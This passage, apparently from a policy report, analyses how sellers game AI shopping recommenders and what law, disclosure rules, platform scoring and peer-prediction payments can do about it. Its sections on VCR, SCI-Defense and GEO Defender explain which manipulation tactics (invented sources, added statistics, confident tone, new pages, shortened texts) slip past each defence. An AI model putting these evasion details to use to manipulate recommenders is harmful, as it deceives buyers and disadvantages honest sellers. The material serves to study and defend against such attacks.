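
A code also needs someone who can detect breaches. Checking AI recommenders' answers is cheap. Wen and colleagues put the cost of an audit that queries the recommenders repeatedly at $50 to $300. But the answers don't show who paid for the pages behind them. AI companies can see the pages but not the payments, and vendors know about the payments but depend on them for income. Rival sellers have the strongest motive to report a breach, but they also have a motive to report breaches that never happened.

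Sellers that agree to limit their marketing also run a legal risk, because competition law in the US, the UK and the EU restricts agreements between rivals, which can include promises to advertise less. In 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled against 1-800 Contacts, an online seller of contact lenses, for agreeing with rivals not to advertise against each other's brand names in search results. A federal appeals court overturned the ruling in 2021, after nearly five years of proceedings. Few companies would sign a GEO code if they expected similar proceedings.

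The risk depends on what the code limits. The law already forbids false claims, so a promise not to make them takes nothing legitimate away from buyers. But much of the waste in the contest model comes from spending itself, and a cap on spending looks more like a cartel. A cap could also protect incumbents. A leader that does best when nobody games the recommender, like the well-known skincare brand, has good reason to propose an agreement that newcomers would regret.

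### Law as an outside enforcer

For a seller, a fine acts like a higher cost of gaming. The expected penalty is the chance of detection times the fine, so a 10% chance of a $50,000 fine adds $5,000 to the expected cost.

The penalty needed depends on whether the threat of retaliation still deters sellers. Suppose the market in Hu's example is worth $100,000 a round and gaming succeeds 56% of the time. If the two sellers also fear each other's retaliation, an expected penalty of less than $600 a round is enough to restore the truce. If they don't, because they can't see each other's conduct or don't expect to stay in the market, the expected penalty has to cancel the whole $23,000 gain from gaming.

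The strongest argument for law is that it can deter a newcomer with no market share to lose and works with any number of sellers. A law also needs the least enforcement where sellers already have reasons to hold back, so an industry code and a law can support each other.

### Fake-review rules in the United States

The FTC's Consumer Reviews Rule, published in late 2024, is the closest thing in US law to a ban on gaming AI recommenders. It prohibits fake reviews, undisclosed reviews by company insiders and their relatives, paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and suppressing bad reviews. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*.

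For the $23,000 temptation, a single maximum fine would deter only if the chance of detection were at least 43%. But if a seller posts 50 fake reviews and a court counts each one separately, the maximum total fine is about $2.7 million, and on paper a 1% chance of detection is enough to deter.

Enforcement has been rare and slow to begin. The FTC announced ten warning letters on December 22, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). The same day, it withdrew an earlier order over fake reviews against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, and linked the decision to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The withdrawal suggests that the agency will pursue those who post fake reviews but not the makers of writing tools.

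In April 2026 the FTC brought a complaint against TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller. It alleged that employees and vendors wrote some of the company's reviews, that customers got free products or discounts for five-star reviews, and that bots ran fake social media profiles. The final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but once the company and its two principals have paid $750,000, the FTC will suspend the rest because they can't afford it. Small sellers will often be in that position, and raising a fine above what a seller can pay doesn't deter it any further.

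In May 2026 the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, seeking civil penalties under the Consumer Reviews Rule. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* summarizes the complaint, which alleges that the purported home-repair business had no technicians, created fake local listings and bought reviews for them.

Gaming is probably least likely to be detected when it promotes ordinary goods, which made up nearly all of the Chinese vendor network's business. TruHeight allegedly made unsupported health claims to parents, and Premium Home Service allegedly took money for repairs that often never came. Regulators found both companies partly because customers had something to complain about, but a buyer who gets a decent office chair on a gamed recommendation never learns that a better one existed.

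### Fake-review rules in the United Kingdom

Since April 2025, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has treated several review practices as automatically unfair, including fake reviews, incentivised reviews without a clear label, and misleading star ratings. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide without going to court that a company has broken the law, and can fine it up to 10% of its global turnover, according to the CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews*. For Pasta Evangelists, a food company with a turnover of £33.2 million, the maximum fine would be about £3.3 million.

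On March 27, 2026, the CMA opened investigations into five companies over reviews. It is examining whether Pasta Evangelists gave customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews, whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews, whether Just Eat's system inflated restaurants' ratings, and whether Autotrader and the review service Feefo left out one-star reviews. It has reached no conclusions. According to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), all five cases were still open in mid-October, although the CMA had by then settled seven of its eight original cases about online pricing.

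CMA's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) reports that the CMA checked over 100 review publishers and wrote to 54 of them, and that 90% then changed their practices. Established companies that host reviews have a reputation to protect and are easy to find, unlike an anonymous account with few followers, so the figure shows little about how GEO vendors would respond.

Many of the people who sell fake reviews are also abroad. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report on the Canadian market, describes brokers who keep up with every improvement in detection and recruit reviewers openly on social media. Honest sellers have no recourse against them and are tempted to buy fake reviews themselves, the same dilemma the shoe firms faced. Osborne wants regulators to put duties on the platforms that host the reviews and on the social networks where brokers recruit.

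### Content with no fake review in it

Much of the gaming aimed at AI recommenders involves no customer reviews. The US rule still covers some of it, because it also bars companies from passing off websites they control as independent sources of reviews or rankings, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Early Reviews Are In* (2026). That ban would apply to a "best of" site secretly run by a mattress company, but probably not to Shopify's lists, because Shopify publishes them on its own blog under its own name.

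Older, broader laws against deception cover some of the rest. The TruHeight order forbids unsupported health claims whether or not they appear in a review, and an invented claim of clinical backing, like the one that led the models to favor a product in the skincare experiment, would be just as open to legal challenge. Buyers may never see the page with the false claim, but they can still be deceived when an AI recommender repeats it.

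UK consumer law may apply to the recommenders themselves. Businesses that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to keep out fake ones, and the CMA's guidance counts "overall summaries" and "rankings" as review information (RPC, *CMA launches 5 x investigations into fake and misleading review practices*). An assistant that summarises reviews for British shoppers could fall under that duty, but none of the five open investigations concerns an AI company. In November 2026, when Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain, the CMA (2026) repeated that consumer law applies to AI agents as it does to any other product. This makes the provider responsible for what its agent tells customers, but leaves open what happens to a seller that misled the agent.

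The competition-law scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that existing Chinese advertising and unfair-competition law already covers sellers who invent rankings, scores or expert tests. On their reading, the authorities don't need to prove that an AI recommender cited the content or that any buyer believed it. A seller therefore can't defend itself by showing that, when tested, ChatGPT recommended it only some of the time, though the results may affect the penalty.

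The scholars find the law much less certain about content that isn't plainly false. They describe a company that pays a vendor to spread claims across many platforms. Each claim is defensible, but the claims are selected and repeated so that the AI's answer is one-sided. It is unclear how a court should judge the overall impression or how anyone would prove that the campaign changed the answer. For proof, the scholars suggest repeated tests over time and records of what the vendor published and when.

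*On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026) proposes four criteria for such cases: truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. A proportionality test could catch a flood of accurate articles that a truthfulness test alone would allow. But honest sellers would find it hard to predict the outcome, since a judge with no experience of filling gaps in a chatbot's information might consider athenahealth's 250,000 words of accurate product information excessive.

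### Mandatory disclosure

A disclosure rule depends only on whether someone paid for the content, not on whether the content is misleading. US law already requires labels on paid advertisements. Wen and colleagues want policymakers to extend that duty to AI answers, so that undisclosed commercial influence in an answer can count as deceptive marketing. The AI company would add a label when a source behind the answer has a commercial tie to the product. Ge reaches a similar result for GEO by applying China's existing duty to label advertising.

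Wen and colleagues would apply the label only when there are clear signs of a commercial tie, such as affiliate links, code that marks a link as sponsored, or funding information in a page's data. They have good reason to be cautious. If 50 of every 1,000 pages an assistant cites were paid placements, and software guessed correctly 90% of the time, it would label 45 paid pages and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the labels would be wrong. A label can also make readers distrust true information. Wen and colleagues suggest wording the label to make clear that a commercial tie doesn't mean the information is wrong, and testing how users react.

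Most clear signs, however, are ones that sellers and publishers choose to leave. A blogger who marks a link as sponsored gets the label, but a vendor that plants the same praise on a forum doesn't. Wen and colleagues warn that firms that hide their motives outperform those that advertise openly, and labeling only open advertisers would widen the gap. They therefore want platforms to demote or exclude sources that conceal paid influence, but this too depends on how likely platforms are to detect them.

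An AI recommender could still use disclosures. A seller has no reason to admit falsely that it paid for an article, so the recommender can rely on the admission even though the seller controls the text. But a missing disclosure is not evidence that an article was unpaid unless concealing payment is risky. The record-keeping that the two Chinese scholars propose would make concealment riskier. If vendors had to keep a list of what they published, where and when, an investigator who caught one vendor could trace all its clients. The researchers who exposed the Chinese network had no such list and had to infer which articles were paid placements.

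## The case for better scoring by the platform

The company that runs an AI recommender already decides how much each signal counts, so it can make gaming less profitable without finding out who paid for an article or proving anything in court. The simplest change is to give less weight to signals that sellers can manipulate.

### Why less weight can give better information

Businesses have more reason to inflate a rating when it counts for more. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, showed that a platform should therefore give ratings less weight than its own data seem to justify.

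Suppose two office chairs deserve ratings of 8 and 6. One maker games its rating, and the platform can't tell which. The platform first assumes that both chairs are worth 7, then moves each estimate up or down by w times the gap between that chair's rating and the pair's average rating. With a weight w of 1, the platform takes ratings at face value, and with a weight of 0 it ignores them. The maker that games adds 2w points to its rating, since it tries harder when ratings count for more.

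At a weight of 1, gaming adds two points. If the weaker chair's maker games its rating, both chairs have ratings of 8 and the platform judges them equal. If the better chair's maker does, the ratings are 10 and 6, and the platform overestimates the gap. Either way, each estimate is off by one point, which is no better than ignoring the ratings.

The average squared error is (1 − w)² + w⁴. The first term comes from making too little use of real differences, and the second comes from gaming.

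| Weight on ratings | Points that gaming adds | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 1.18 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| 0.74 | 1.48 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A platform that keeps refitting the weight it puts on ratings to the latest data ends up at 0.68, the best weight for the amount of gaming that weight causes. But 0.59 gives a smaller error. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 would barely increase the error if the ratings stayed the same, and even a slight reduction makes sellers game less, so the ratings become more accurate.

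The gain is modest, about 9% less error. Any weight below 1 keeps the chairs in the right order, so the benefit is a more accurate estimate of how much better one chair is than another, which matters when a recommender weighs quality against price.

Gaming causes errors in this model because sellers do it unequally. If both makers added the same number of points, the platform could subtract those points, unless both ratings had hit the top of the scale.

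The advice can also reverse when the platform values the skill that makes a seller good at gaming, for example because a firm that writes persuasive pages also writes clear assembly instructions. With the numbers above, the platform should give ratings more weight than they would get from refitting once that skill makes up over 38% of what it cares about. The same can happen when the sellers' effort is useful in itself, as when a carmaker publishes its full manuals.

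### Why the discount is hard to keep

Once the platform lowers the weight to 0.59, sellers game less and the ratings become more reliable. A weight of 0.74 then fits the new data best, and it would cut the error to 0.26 if sellers didn't react. But sellers would respond to the higher weight by gaming more, and the error would rise to 0.37, higher than before the platform lowered the weight.

To maintain the discount, the platform has to keep using a formula that its own tests show it could improve. A system that retrains automatically on recent data will undo the discount even if no one decides to.

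Competition makes this harder. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underuses credit data loses out to banks that don't. AI recommenders face a similar problem because a seller can write one page for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. If only one of them discounts the page, the seller will game almost as much as before, and that assistant will give up useful information for little in return. The platforms therefore have a collective action problem of their own. Frankel and Kartik treat Google and Amazon as each large enough to change sellers' behaviour, which may not be true of any one AI assistant.

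One solution is to separate the party that scores sellers from the party that makes the decision. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, modelled an intermediary that sees several signals, commits to a formula and passes on only the total. Credit-scoring companies do much the same for lenders. The best formula gives some signals too little weight and others too much, so that the total is right on average. A lender that sees only the total can't undo this weighting.

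An AI company could have its ranking system read the ratings and reviews and give the language model only a quality score. Today the model reads the pages directly, so nothing stops it from giving a seller's claims full weight. But a quality score alone wouldn't give the model enough information to recommend a chair for someone with a bad back.

The gain may also be tiny. Ball gives an example with two equally accurate signals, where sellers' ability to game the second varies twice as much as their ability to game the first. Solving it shows that the best score moves the weights from about 0.34 and 0.28 to 0.35 and 0.27, which reduces the error by less than 1%. With a single signal, separation achieves nothing in this model, because the decision-maker can work out the signal from the score.

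### A field test in Kenya

In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a scoring rule designed to anticipate gaming. They built a smartphone app that guessed things about people from how they used their phones and paid them according to the guess. One message offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that the user was a high earner. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), lists 1,557 participants.

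The researchers first paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, to learn how easily people could fake each one. Participants found it easier to send more texts than to make more calls, and easier to increase outgoing messages than incoming ones. The researchers then trained a scoring rule that took these responses into account. When they told participants how the scoring worked, the standard rule's performance fell by 17% and the new rule's fell by 6%.

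This suggests a platform could publish its formula without losing much accuracy, provided it first measured how easily sellers could fake each signal. But the Kenyan participants were individuals who stood to gain a few dollars. A seller can hire a GEO agency, and new methods keep making gaming easier, so the platform would have to keep measuring.

### Why penalties alone run out

A platform could also leave its weights alone and demote pages that look gamed. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, calculated how strong that penalty should be. In their model, a page is more likely to be cited the better its content is and less likely the more signs of manipulation it shows. Their formula for the best penalty, in simpler notation, is

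α = (B − Fρ)/D, or zero if that is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| B | Visibility that gamed pages lose when the platform starts to penalize them | 0.3 |
| F | Cost of demoting good pages if signs of gaming and quality always went together | 0.5 |
| ρ | Correlation between signs of gaming and real quality | 0 to 1 |
| D | How quickly the benefit of a stronger penalty runs out | 1 |

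When signs of gaming are uncorrelated with quality, the best penalty is 0.3. It falls to 0.15 at a correlation of 0.3 and to zero at 0.6 or higher, where any penalty would lose the platform more by demoting good pages than it would gain by demoting gamed ones.

High correlations are plausible because GEO often copies features of good pages, such as clear headings, statistics and named sources, which help readers and also attract citations. In Hu's futile defence region, filters are too weak to change sellers' behaviour, but here the platform would choose a weak penalty even if a strong one cost nothing to build.

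The result is an approximation for small penalties and assumes one platform and one group of sellers. The penalty reaches zero only if F is larger than B, so a platform that cares little about wrongly demoting good pages would always keep some penalty.

Xu's team also simulated sellers and a platform that adapted to each other over five rounds. The platform labelled suspicious pages, ranked them lower and warned the model about them, while software kept rewriting the sellers' pages to win citations. Under this defence, the software added "over 100 unique dinosaurs" to a page about video games, though the original page didn't support that detail. Sellers can learn from a penalty what to avoid, but it doesn't make honest improvements any more profitable.

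### Credit for checkable facts

Xu's team therefore combined the penalty with a reward, in a system called VCR (verifiable-content rewards). When a page changes, software counts the facts that the old version supports and the new one makes easier to find. Each fact earns credit, up to a cap.

In one example, a seller rewrites a page for earbuds to emphasize the eight-hour battery life, the sweat resistance and the weight of each bud. The earlier page supports all three facts, so they earn credit. It doesn't support the phrases "expert-recommended" and "industry-leading", so they earn no credit and make the page look more suspicious.

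The suspicion score comes from the platform's record of past rewrites. Software infers which tactics sellers have been using, checks how closely a page matches them and multiplies the result by how much the page has recently changed. VCR then subtracts the credit. If the earbud page had a suspicion score of 0.5 and each fact earned 0.1, its final score would be 0.2.

The platform lists the pages with the lowest scores first for the model and adds a warning about suspicious tactics. It doesn't remove any pages, so the model can still cite a suspicious one that has information no other page offers.

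The main attraction of VCR is that it changes what sellers compete over. If one earbud maker gains by displaying its battery life, its rivals can display theirs too. Once they all do, their credits cancel out, as gaming efforts do, but buyers get more useful pages. Stating a fact also costs little, so sellers waste less money than in a contest between GEO agencies.

### How VCR performed

Xu's team tested VCR on sets of shopping, general knowledge and research questions, with up to 1,000 questions in each. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers, with five pages to draw on for each question. The team compared VCR with three other defences: the warning system described above, removing suspicious pages, and deleting phrases typical of GEO.

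Each defence's score was the sum of two percentages. The first is the share of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence took away. The second is the change in the sellers' visibility compared with their original pages. VCR had the highest total in all nine combinations of question set and model, beating the strongest other defence by 2.2 to 24.1 points, with an average of 12.1.

However, the total is a poor measure of a defence, because one that does nothing can score higher than one that works. For shopping questions on Gemini, the results imply that if the original pages had a visibility of 100, the rewritten pages had about 119 with no defence and 102 with VCR. VCR scored 14.4 points for that drop and 2.2 for leaving sellers slightly above 100, for a total of 16.6. A defence that did nothing would have left the pages at 119 and scored 19.4.

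The total is positive whenever rewriting would have raised visibility with no defence in place, however well the defence works. Under the warning system, the rewritten pages would have reached only about 101 with no defence, so there was almost no gain to score. VCR therefore leads mainly because sellers in its simulation wrote pages that attracted more citations.

Those pages seem to have been somewhat better. On shopping questions, an AI judge gave them 0.82 for factual accuracy, against 0.79 for the best of the other defences. The answers improved less, scoring 0.520 against 0.515.

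For shopping questions on Gemini, the researchers also tried five methods of rewriting pages, and VCR had the highest total against each. When they told the seller's software exactly how VCR worked, its total fell but stayed well above the warning system's.

### What the fact check misses

VCR checks a page against the seller's own earlier text, so it rewards consistency even when the claims are false. If the first version of the page claimed eight hours of battery life and the earbuds last four, moving that claim to the top earns the same credit as moving a true one. Xu's team acknowledge this limit.

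They also tested counting other web pages as support for a claim. When the attacker created a page supporting its own false claims, many of those claims escaped the penalty. Checking against the earlier version avoids that problem because a seller can't change a copy the platform has already saved. But a seller that plans ahead can put the false claim in the first version.

VCR has a bigger gap in how it handles new pages. A page with no earlier version can't earn credit, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. VCR also multiplies suspicion by the size of the recent change, and counts that change as zero when the platform has no record of one. A new page therefore scores zero, however gamed it looks, and ranks ahead of an established page whose redesign raised suspicion without earning enough credit to offset it.

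Much of the gaming aimed at AI recommenders uses new pages. The fake deodorant had a new website, and the Chinese vendor network published new articles. Xu's team argue that VCR covers much of the web, citing older research in which about 40% of pages changed within a week and about 8% were new. But a GEO vendor can choose whether to change existing pages or publish new ones, and under VCR it would publish new ones.

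### How well detectors work

Other defences judge a page without comparing it to an earlier version. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for five persuasion techniques: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, false urgency, attacks on competitors, and stories that lead the reader to a verdict. The system usually flags a page that makes strong use of even one technique and moves it to the bottom of the ranking. Two simpler checks look for unnatural text and inflated relevance.

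The researchers tested SCI-Defense mainly on text produced by CORE, the method that did best on most assistants in the live-web experiment by Kong's team. In one case, CORE added a story about trying several brands to a listing for a car engine hose, and the hose rose from tenth place to first. SCI-Defense blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed a page into the top three.

It did much worse against other kinds of gaming.

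| Type of text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Made-up reviews (CORE) | 96.2% |
| Step-by-step arguments for the product (CORE) | 89.6% |
| Invented expert quotations | 69.8% |
| Invented sources | 12.7% |
| Added statistics | 2.7% |
| A more confident tone | 2.1% |
| Long lists of possible uses | 0.8% |
| Honest edits for style | 1.7% |
| Original listings and web passages | 1.2% |

The system flagged statistics and a confident tone hardly more often than honest edits. These tactics were also weaker in the test, though long lists of uses still raised a product's rank 17.5% of the time. If the system flags a seller's persuasive story, the seller can switch to one of these tactics.

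As with disclosure labels, even with a 1.2% error rate, many of the flagged sellers can be honest when gaming is rare. If 100 of 10,000 listings used CORE, SCI-Defense would catch about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 119 honest ones. If 1,000 listings used CORE, only about a tenth of the flagged listings would be honest. Each flag records the technique that triggered it, so sellers have something specific to appeal.

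Cruder defences harm more honest sellers. When the researchers paraphrased every listing before ranking, 4.0% of honest products dropped out of the top three, and cutting every listing to 500 characters pushed out 4.5%. SCI-Defense pushed out only 0.6%, though all three defences blocked CORE about equally well.

The main weakness is that sellers can adapt. The CORE texts were long, with a median of 4,444 characters against 1,240 for honest ones. When the researchers shortened them to the length of honest texts, the share that reached the top three fell from 51% to under 20%, and SCI-Defense barely reduced it further. Yu's team didn't fully test the system against attackers who know the five techniques. They also used GPT-4o mini to write the attacks, rank the products and do most of the judging, so the results may not carry over to current models. TopCited.ai, a company listed among the paper's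 affiliations, already uses the system.

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For their system, GEO Defender, they trained a ranking model on 36 examples to place original pages above versions rewritten for GEO. They also gave the language model written advice on using sources, drawn from the system's earlier successes and failures.

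Each test question had ten pages, one of them rewritten, and the ranking model passed five of the ten to the language model. Across five language models and seven GEO methods, the share of answers that relied on the rewritten page fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. The answers used honest sources about as much as before.

Telling the model to beware of manipulated sources lowered the share only to 47.0%. With GPT-5.5 the share fell further, from 45% to 36%, but the model also used honest sources less. A filter for unnatural text had almost no effect, because GEO text usually reads well.

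GEO Defender's weakness is that its ranking model learned to demote optimization itself, whether or not it misled anyone, because the rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals. The paper reports no error rate for honest sellers that rewrite their pages. They could do worse than if they had changed nothing, since a typical page has an even chance of being among the five passed to the model that writes the answer, while the rewritten pages supported only 6% of answers.

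The 2026 defences therefore treat honest GEO differently. Athenahealth updated its old product pages with accurate details, the kind of change GEO Defender is trained to demote. SCI-Defense would probably have ignored the change. VCR would have credited any facts already on the old pages but treated the new ones as unsupported, even though they were true.

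## The case for paying reviewers by peer prediction

A platform can use better scoring to detect pages that look gamed, but not to check whether the earbuds on a page last eight hours. People who bought the earbuds know, but they gain little by writing an honest review, and a seller's discount may tempt them to write a false one. The platform could pay for honest reviews, but it seems to need to know the truth already to recognise them.

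Peer prediction pays a reviewer according to how well their review predicts another reviewer's report. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the method and proved that each reviewer earns most by being honest, provided the others are honest too.

### How the payments work

The simplest scheme would pay reviewers for agreeing with each other, but it would discourage unhappy buyers of popular products from reporting honestly. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a buyer who has a bad experience can still expect the next buyer to have a good one 54% of the time, so that buyer would expect to earn more by reporting "good".

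Peer prediction pays for a forecast instead. The platform begins with estimates of how common good products are and how often buyers like good and bad ones. It then takes four steps:

1. A buyer reports "good" or "bad".
2. The platform uses that report to work out the chance that another buyer, the peer, will report "good".
3. The platform checks what the peer reported.
4. It pays the first buyer according to how accurate the forecast was.

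Buyers don't have to calculate anything. An honest report lets the platform make the best forecast it can from that buyer's experience, and a false report makes the forecast worse.

The payment formula must be a proper scoring rule, which pays the most on average for the true forecast. The quadratic rule, one of three that Miller and colleagues discuss, pays twice the probability the forecast gave to the peer's actual report, minus the sum of the squared probabilities it gave to the two possible reports.

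### A worked example

Suppose half of all new earbuds are good. Buyers have a good experience 80% of the time with good earbuds and 30% of the time with bad ones.

A bad experience lowers the chance that the earbuds are good from 50% to 22% (0.10/0.45). The chance that a peer reports "good" is then 0.22 × 0.8 + 0.78 × 0.3 = 0.41. After a good experience, the same steps give 0.66. The quadratic rule converts these two forecasts into payments, in points.

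| | Peer reports "good" | Peer reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer reports "good"** | 0.774 | 0.119 |
| **Buyer reports "bad"** | 0.306 | 0.662 |

A buyer with a bad experience expects 0.41 × 0.306 + 0.59 × 0.662 = 0.516 points for an honest review and 0.388 for a dishonest one. A buyer with a good experience expects 0.554 for an honest review and 0.426 for a dishonest one.

A reviewer who lies loses 0.128 points in both cases, which is twice the square of the gap between the two forecasts, 0.66 and 0.41. Honest reviewers therefore score much higher than liars only when one buyer's experience reveals a lot about the next buyer's.

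### Why universal praise pays better

The proof assumes that a buyer's peers are honest. If every buyer instead reports "good" without opening the box, each earns 0.774 points, compared with an average of 0.537 when everyone is honest. No buyer gains by deviating, because a lone "bad" report earns 0.306. Buyers would also earn more than honest ones if they all reported "bad", at 0.662 points each, but no seller would encourage that.

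*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for economic theory, notes that honesty is only one of many stable outcomes under peer prediction, and that uninformative outcomes can pay at least as well.

Miller and colleagues partly solve the collusion problem. The platform can make reviewers fund each other's payments, so that the total is always zero and reviewers as a group can't gain by colluding. But a reviewer who always reports "good" still avoids the work of trying the product, which an honest reviewer has to do. Reviewers would also have to accept owing money after an unlucky match, up to 0.655 points in this example.

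They also suggest choosing each reviewer's peer at random after the reports are in, and sending an expert to check products with suspicious ratings. Random matching makes it harder for two friends to coordinate, but buyers can all report "good" without communicating.

### The cost of outbidding a seller

Miller and colleagues expected that vendors might bribe reviewers. They propose multiplying all the payments until a reviewer would lose more by lying than the bribe is worth. Since lying loses a reviewer 0.128 points, offsetting a $10 bribe requires paying about $78 per point.

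Payments at that scale run from about $9 to $61. The platform can subtract $9 from all of them without changing anyone's incentives, which leaves an honest reviewer with about $33 on average. The seller needs to bribe only the 45% of buyers who had a bad experience, so its offer costs at most $4.50 per review, about a seventh of what the platform spends.

The ratio gets worse in ordinary conditions.

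| Situation | Cost of a lie, in points | Scale needed against a $10 bribe |
|---|---|---|
| New product, honest peers | 0.128 | $78 |
| 20% of peers always report "good" | 0.082 | $123 |
| 50% of peers always report "good" | 0.032 | $314 |
| Honest peers, after three good reviews in a row | 0.009 | $1,075 |

Bought reviews raise the cost because they reveal nothing about the product, which brings the two forecasts closer together. Three good reviews also raise the cost, because the product is then 95% likely to be good and a fourth buyer's experience hardly changes the forecast. The platform can avoid this second problem by keeping reviews secret until it has a batch, as Miller and colleagues propose for other reasons, but shoppers then have to wait for them.

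The second and third rows assume that the platform knows how many reviews are bought. If it doesn't and keeps the original payments, once 21% of peers always report "good", an unhappy buyer who knows this earns more by lying, even without a bribe.

The more serious gap is that the seller isn't a player in the model. Miller and colleagues treat the bribe as a fixed sum to overcome, but a real seller can raise its offer. The shoe firm that captured $40,000 worth of recommendations by gaming alone could pay up to $400 for each of 100 false reviews. To match that, the platform would need a scale of about $3,100 and would pay honest reviewers about $1,300 each.

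Later research has mostly not addressed this gap. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) applies peer prediction to judging AI output and studies deliberate tampering, noting that earlier work typically assumes honest reporting.

### Comparing answers across many products

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh designed a payment rule under which a reviewer who praises everything earns nothing on average, and Victor Shnayder and colleagues extended it in 2016 to questions with more than two answers. Two reviewers rate several of the same products. Each earns a point when their reports on the same product match, and loses a point when their reports on two different products match. The platform doesn't need to know in advance how common good products are.

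In the earbud example, honest reviewers' reports match 63% of the time on the same product and 50.5% of the time on different products, so each reviewer earns 0.125 points on average. Reviewers who always report "good" match every time in both comparisons and earn nothing.

The scheme does not remove the bribery problem. A false "good" lowers a reviewer's score by 0.28 points on average, so offsetting a $10 bribe requires a scale of $36 per point, and payments can then fall anywhere between minus $36 and plus $36. These swings average out for reviewers who rate many products, but not for someone who bought one pair of earbuds.

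Peer prediction also fails if reviewers share a list of products to praise. Suppose a network of reviewers praises the half of all products whose sellers have paid and criticises the rest. Its members' reports always match when they review the same product, but match only half the time when they review different products, so each member earns 0.5 points, four times what honest reviewers get. The mathematical guarantee assumes that reviewers' reports resemble each other only because they tried the same product, and a shared list breaks that assumption.

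### Comparing a review with several others

The computer scientists Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings studied how to pay reviewers so that they don't gain by colluding to lie. Their method compares each review with several others and uses a computer to search for such payments.

A simple version of the idea works for the earbuds. Each buyer is compared with three peers. A buyer who reports "good" earns one point if exactly two of the three also report "good", and a buyer who reports "bad" earns one point if exactly one of the three reports "good". Unanimous groups earn nothing.

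If the peers are honest, a buyer with a good experience expects 0.33 points for an honest review and 0.19 for a false one, while a buyer with a bad experience expects 0.36 and 0.23. Honest reviews therefore still earn more than false ones, and buyers no longer gain by all giving praise.

But payments like these protect against only some conspiracies. A seller with four accounts that serve as each other's peers could post three "good" reports and one "bad" one. The platform would pay three of the seller's accounts a full point each, more than twice the honest average of 0.35, and the product would have a 75% approval rate.

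### What people did in an experiment

In 2014 Alice Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction in an online experiment called "Trick or Treat". Participants played a repeated game in real time, and their pay depended on how their reports compared with other players'.

The players learned to coordinate on reports that carried no information. They did not settle on honesty, even in versions of the game where some of the uninformative outcomes were unattractive or impossible. When the researchers removed peer prediction, most players told the truth consistently.

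Peer prediction payments could teach reviewers to stop being honest, which is a serious problem for any platform that relies mostly on honest volunteers. But no seller was offering the players money, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a flat fee would keep reviewers honest where bribes are common. Peer prediction makes most sense where reviewers already have a reason to lie, but the platform also has to pay the most there.

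Reviewers can also agree without doing the work by all judging something easy to see. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, cite a 2016 result in which all reviewers do better this way. Buyers of earbuds, for example, could all rate the packaging, which takes a few seconds and looks the same to everyone.

### Letting a language model make the forecast

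AI removes two practical obstacles to peer prediction. The first is that the platform needs starting estimates. Miller and colleagues proposed taking these from a site's past ratings, but past ratings can't predict the wording of a written review. The second is that the method reduces an experience to a simple report. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) points out that most results assume each kind of experience has its own report, which makes it unclear how the schemes would work in practice. For example, a buyer whose earbuds sound excellent but hurt after an hour could honestly report either "good" or "bad".

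Lu and colleagues use a language model to make the forecast from the text. The model reads one review and takes the role of a second reviewer of the same item. Software then calculates, word by word, the probability the model assigns to the actual second review. The more the first review raises that probability, the more its author earns.

Reviews can also resemble each other in style or in the obvious facts they mention, so the researchers first had a model rewrite each review as a plain set of judgments. In a second version, they also gave the forecasting model a short description of the item, so a review that only repeated the description would earn nothing extra.

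Lu and colleagues tested the method on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and on about 198,000 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. When they replaced a real review with a worse one, the score fell on average. The table gives estimates of how often the original review would score higher than the worse one, where chance would give 50%. The estimates are based on the averages and spreads that Lu and colleagues report, and assume that the score differences follow a bell curve.

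| What replaced the original review | Conference reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A review of a different item | 84% | 68% |
| The same review without half its judgments | 80% | 53% |
| The same review without half its sentences | 63% | 53% |
| A review written by GPT-3.5 | 70% | not tested |
| A review written by GPT-4 | 56% | not tested |
| A review written by GPT-4, with the paper's abstract given to the forecaster | 64% | not tested |

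The method works much better on expert reviews than on restaurant reviews, which are shorter and more varied. On Yelp, cutting half the sentences lowered the score by only 0.5 points on average, while the change for individual reviews typically varied by about 7 points. A reviewer would have to write roughly 870 reviews before the average reward for fuller ones was clearly distinguishable from noise. Few people review that many restaurants, so the payments would seem random to most reviewers.

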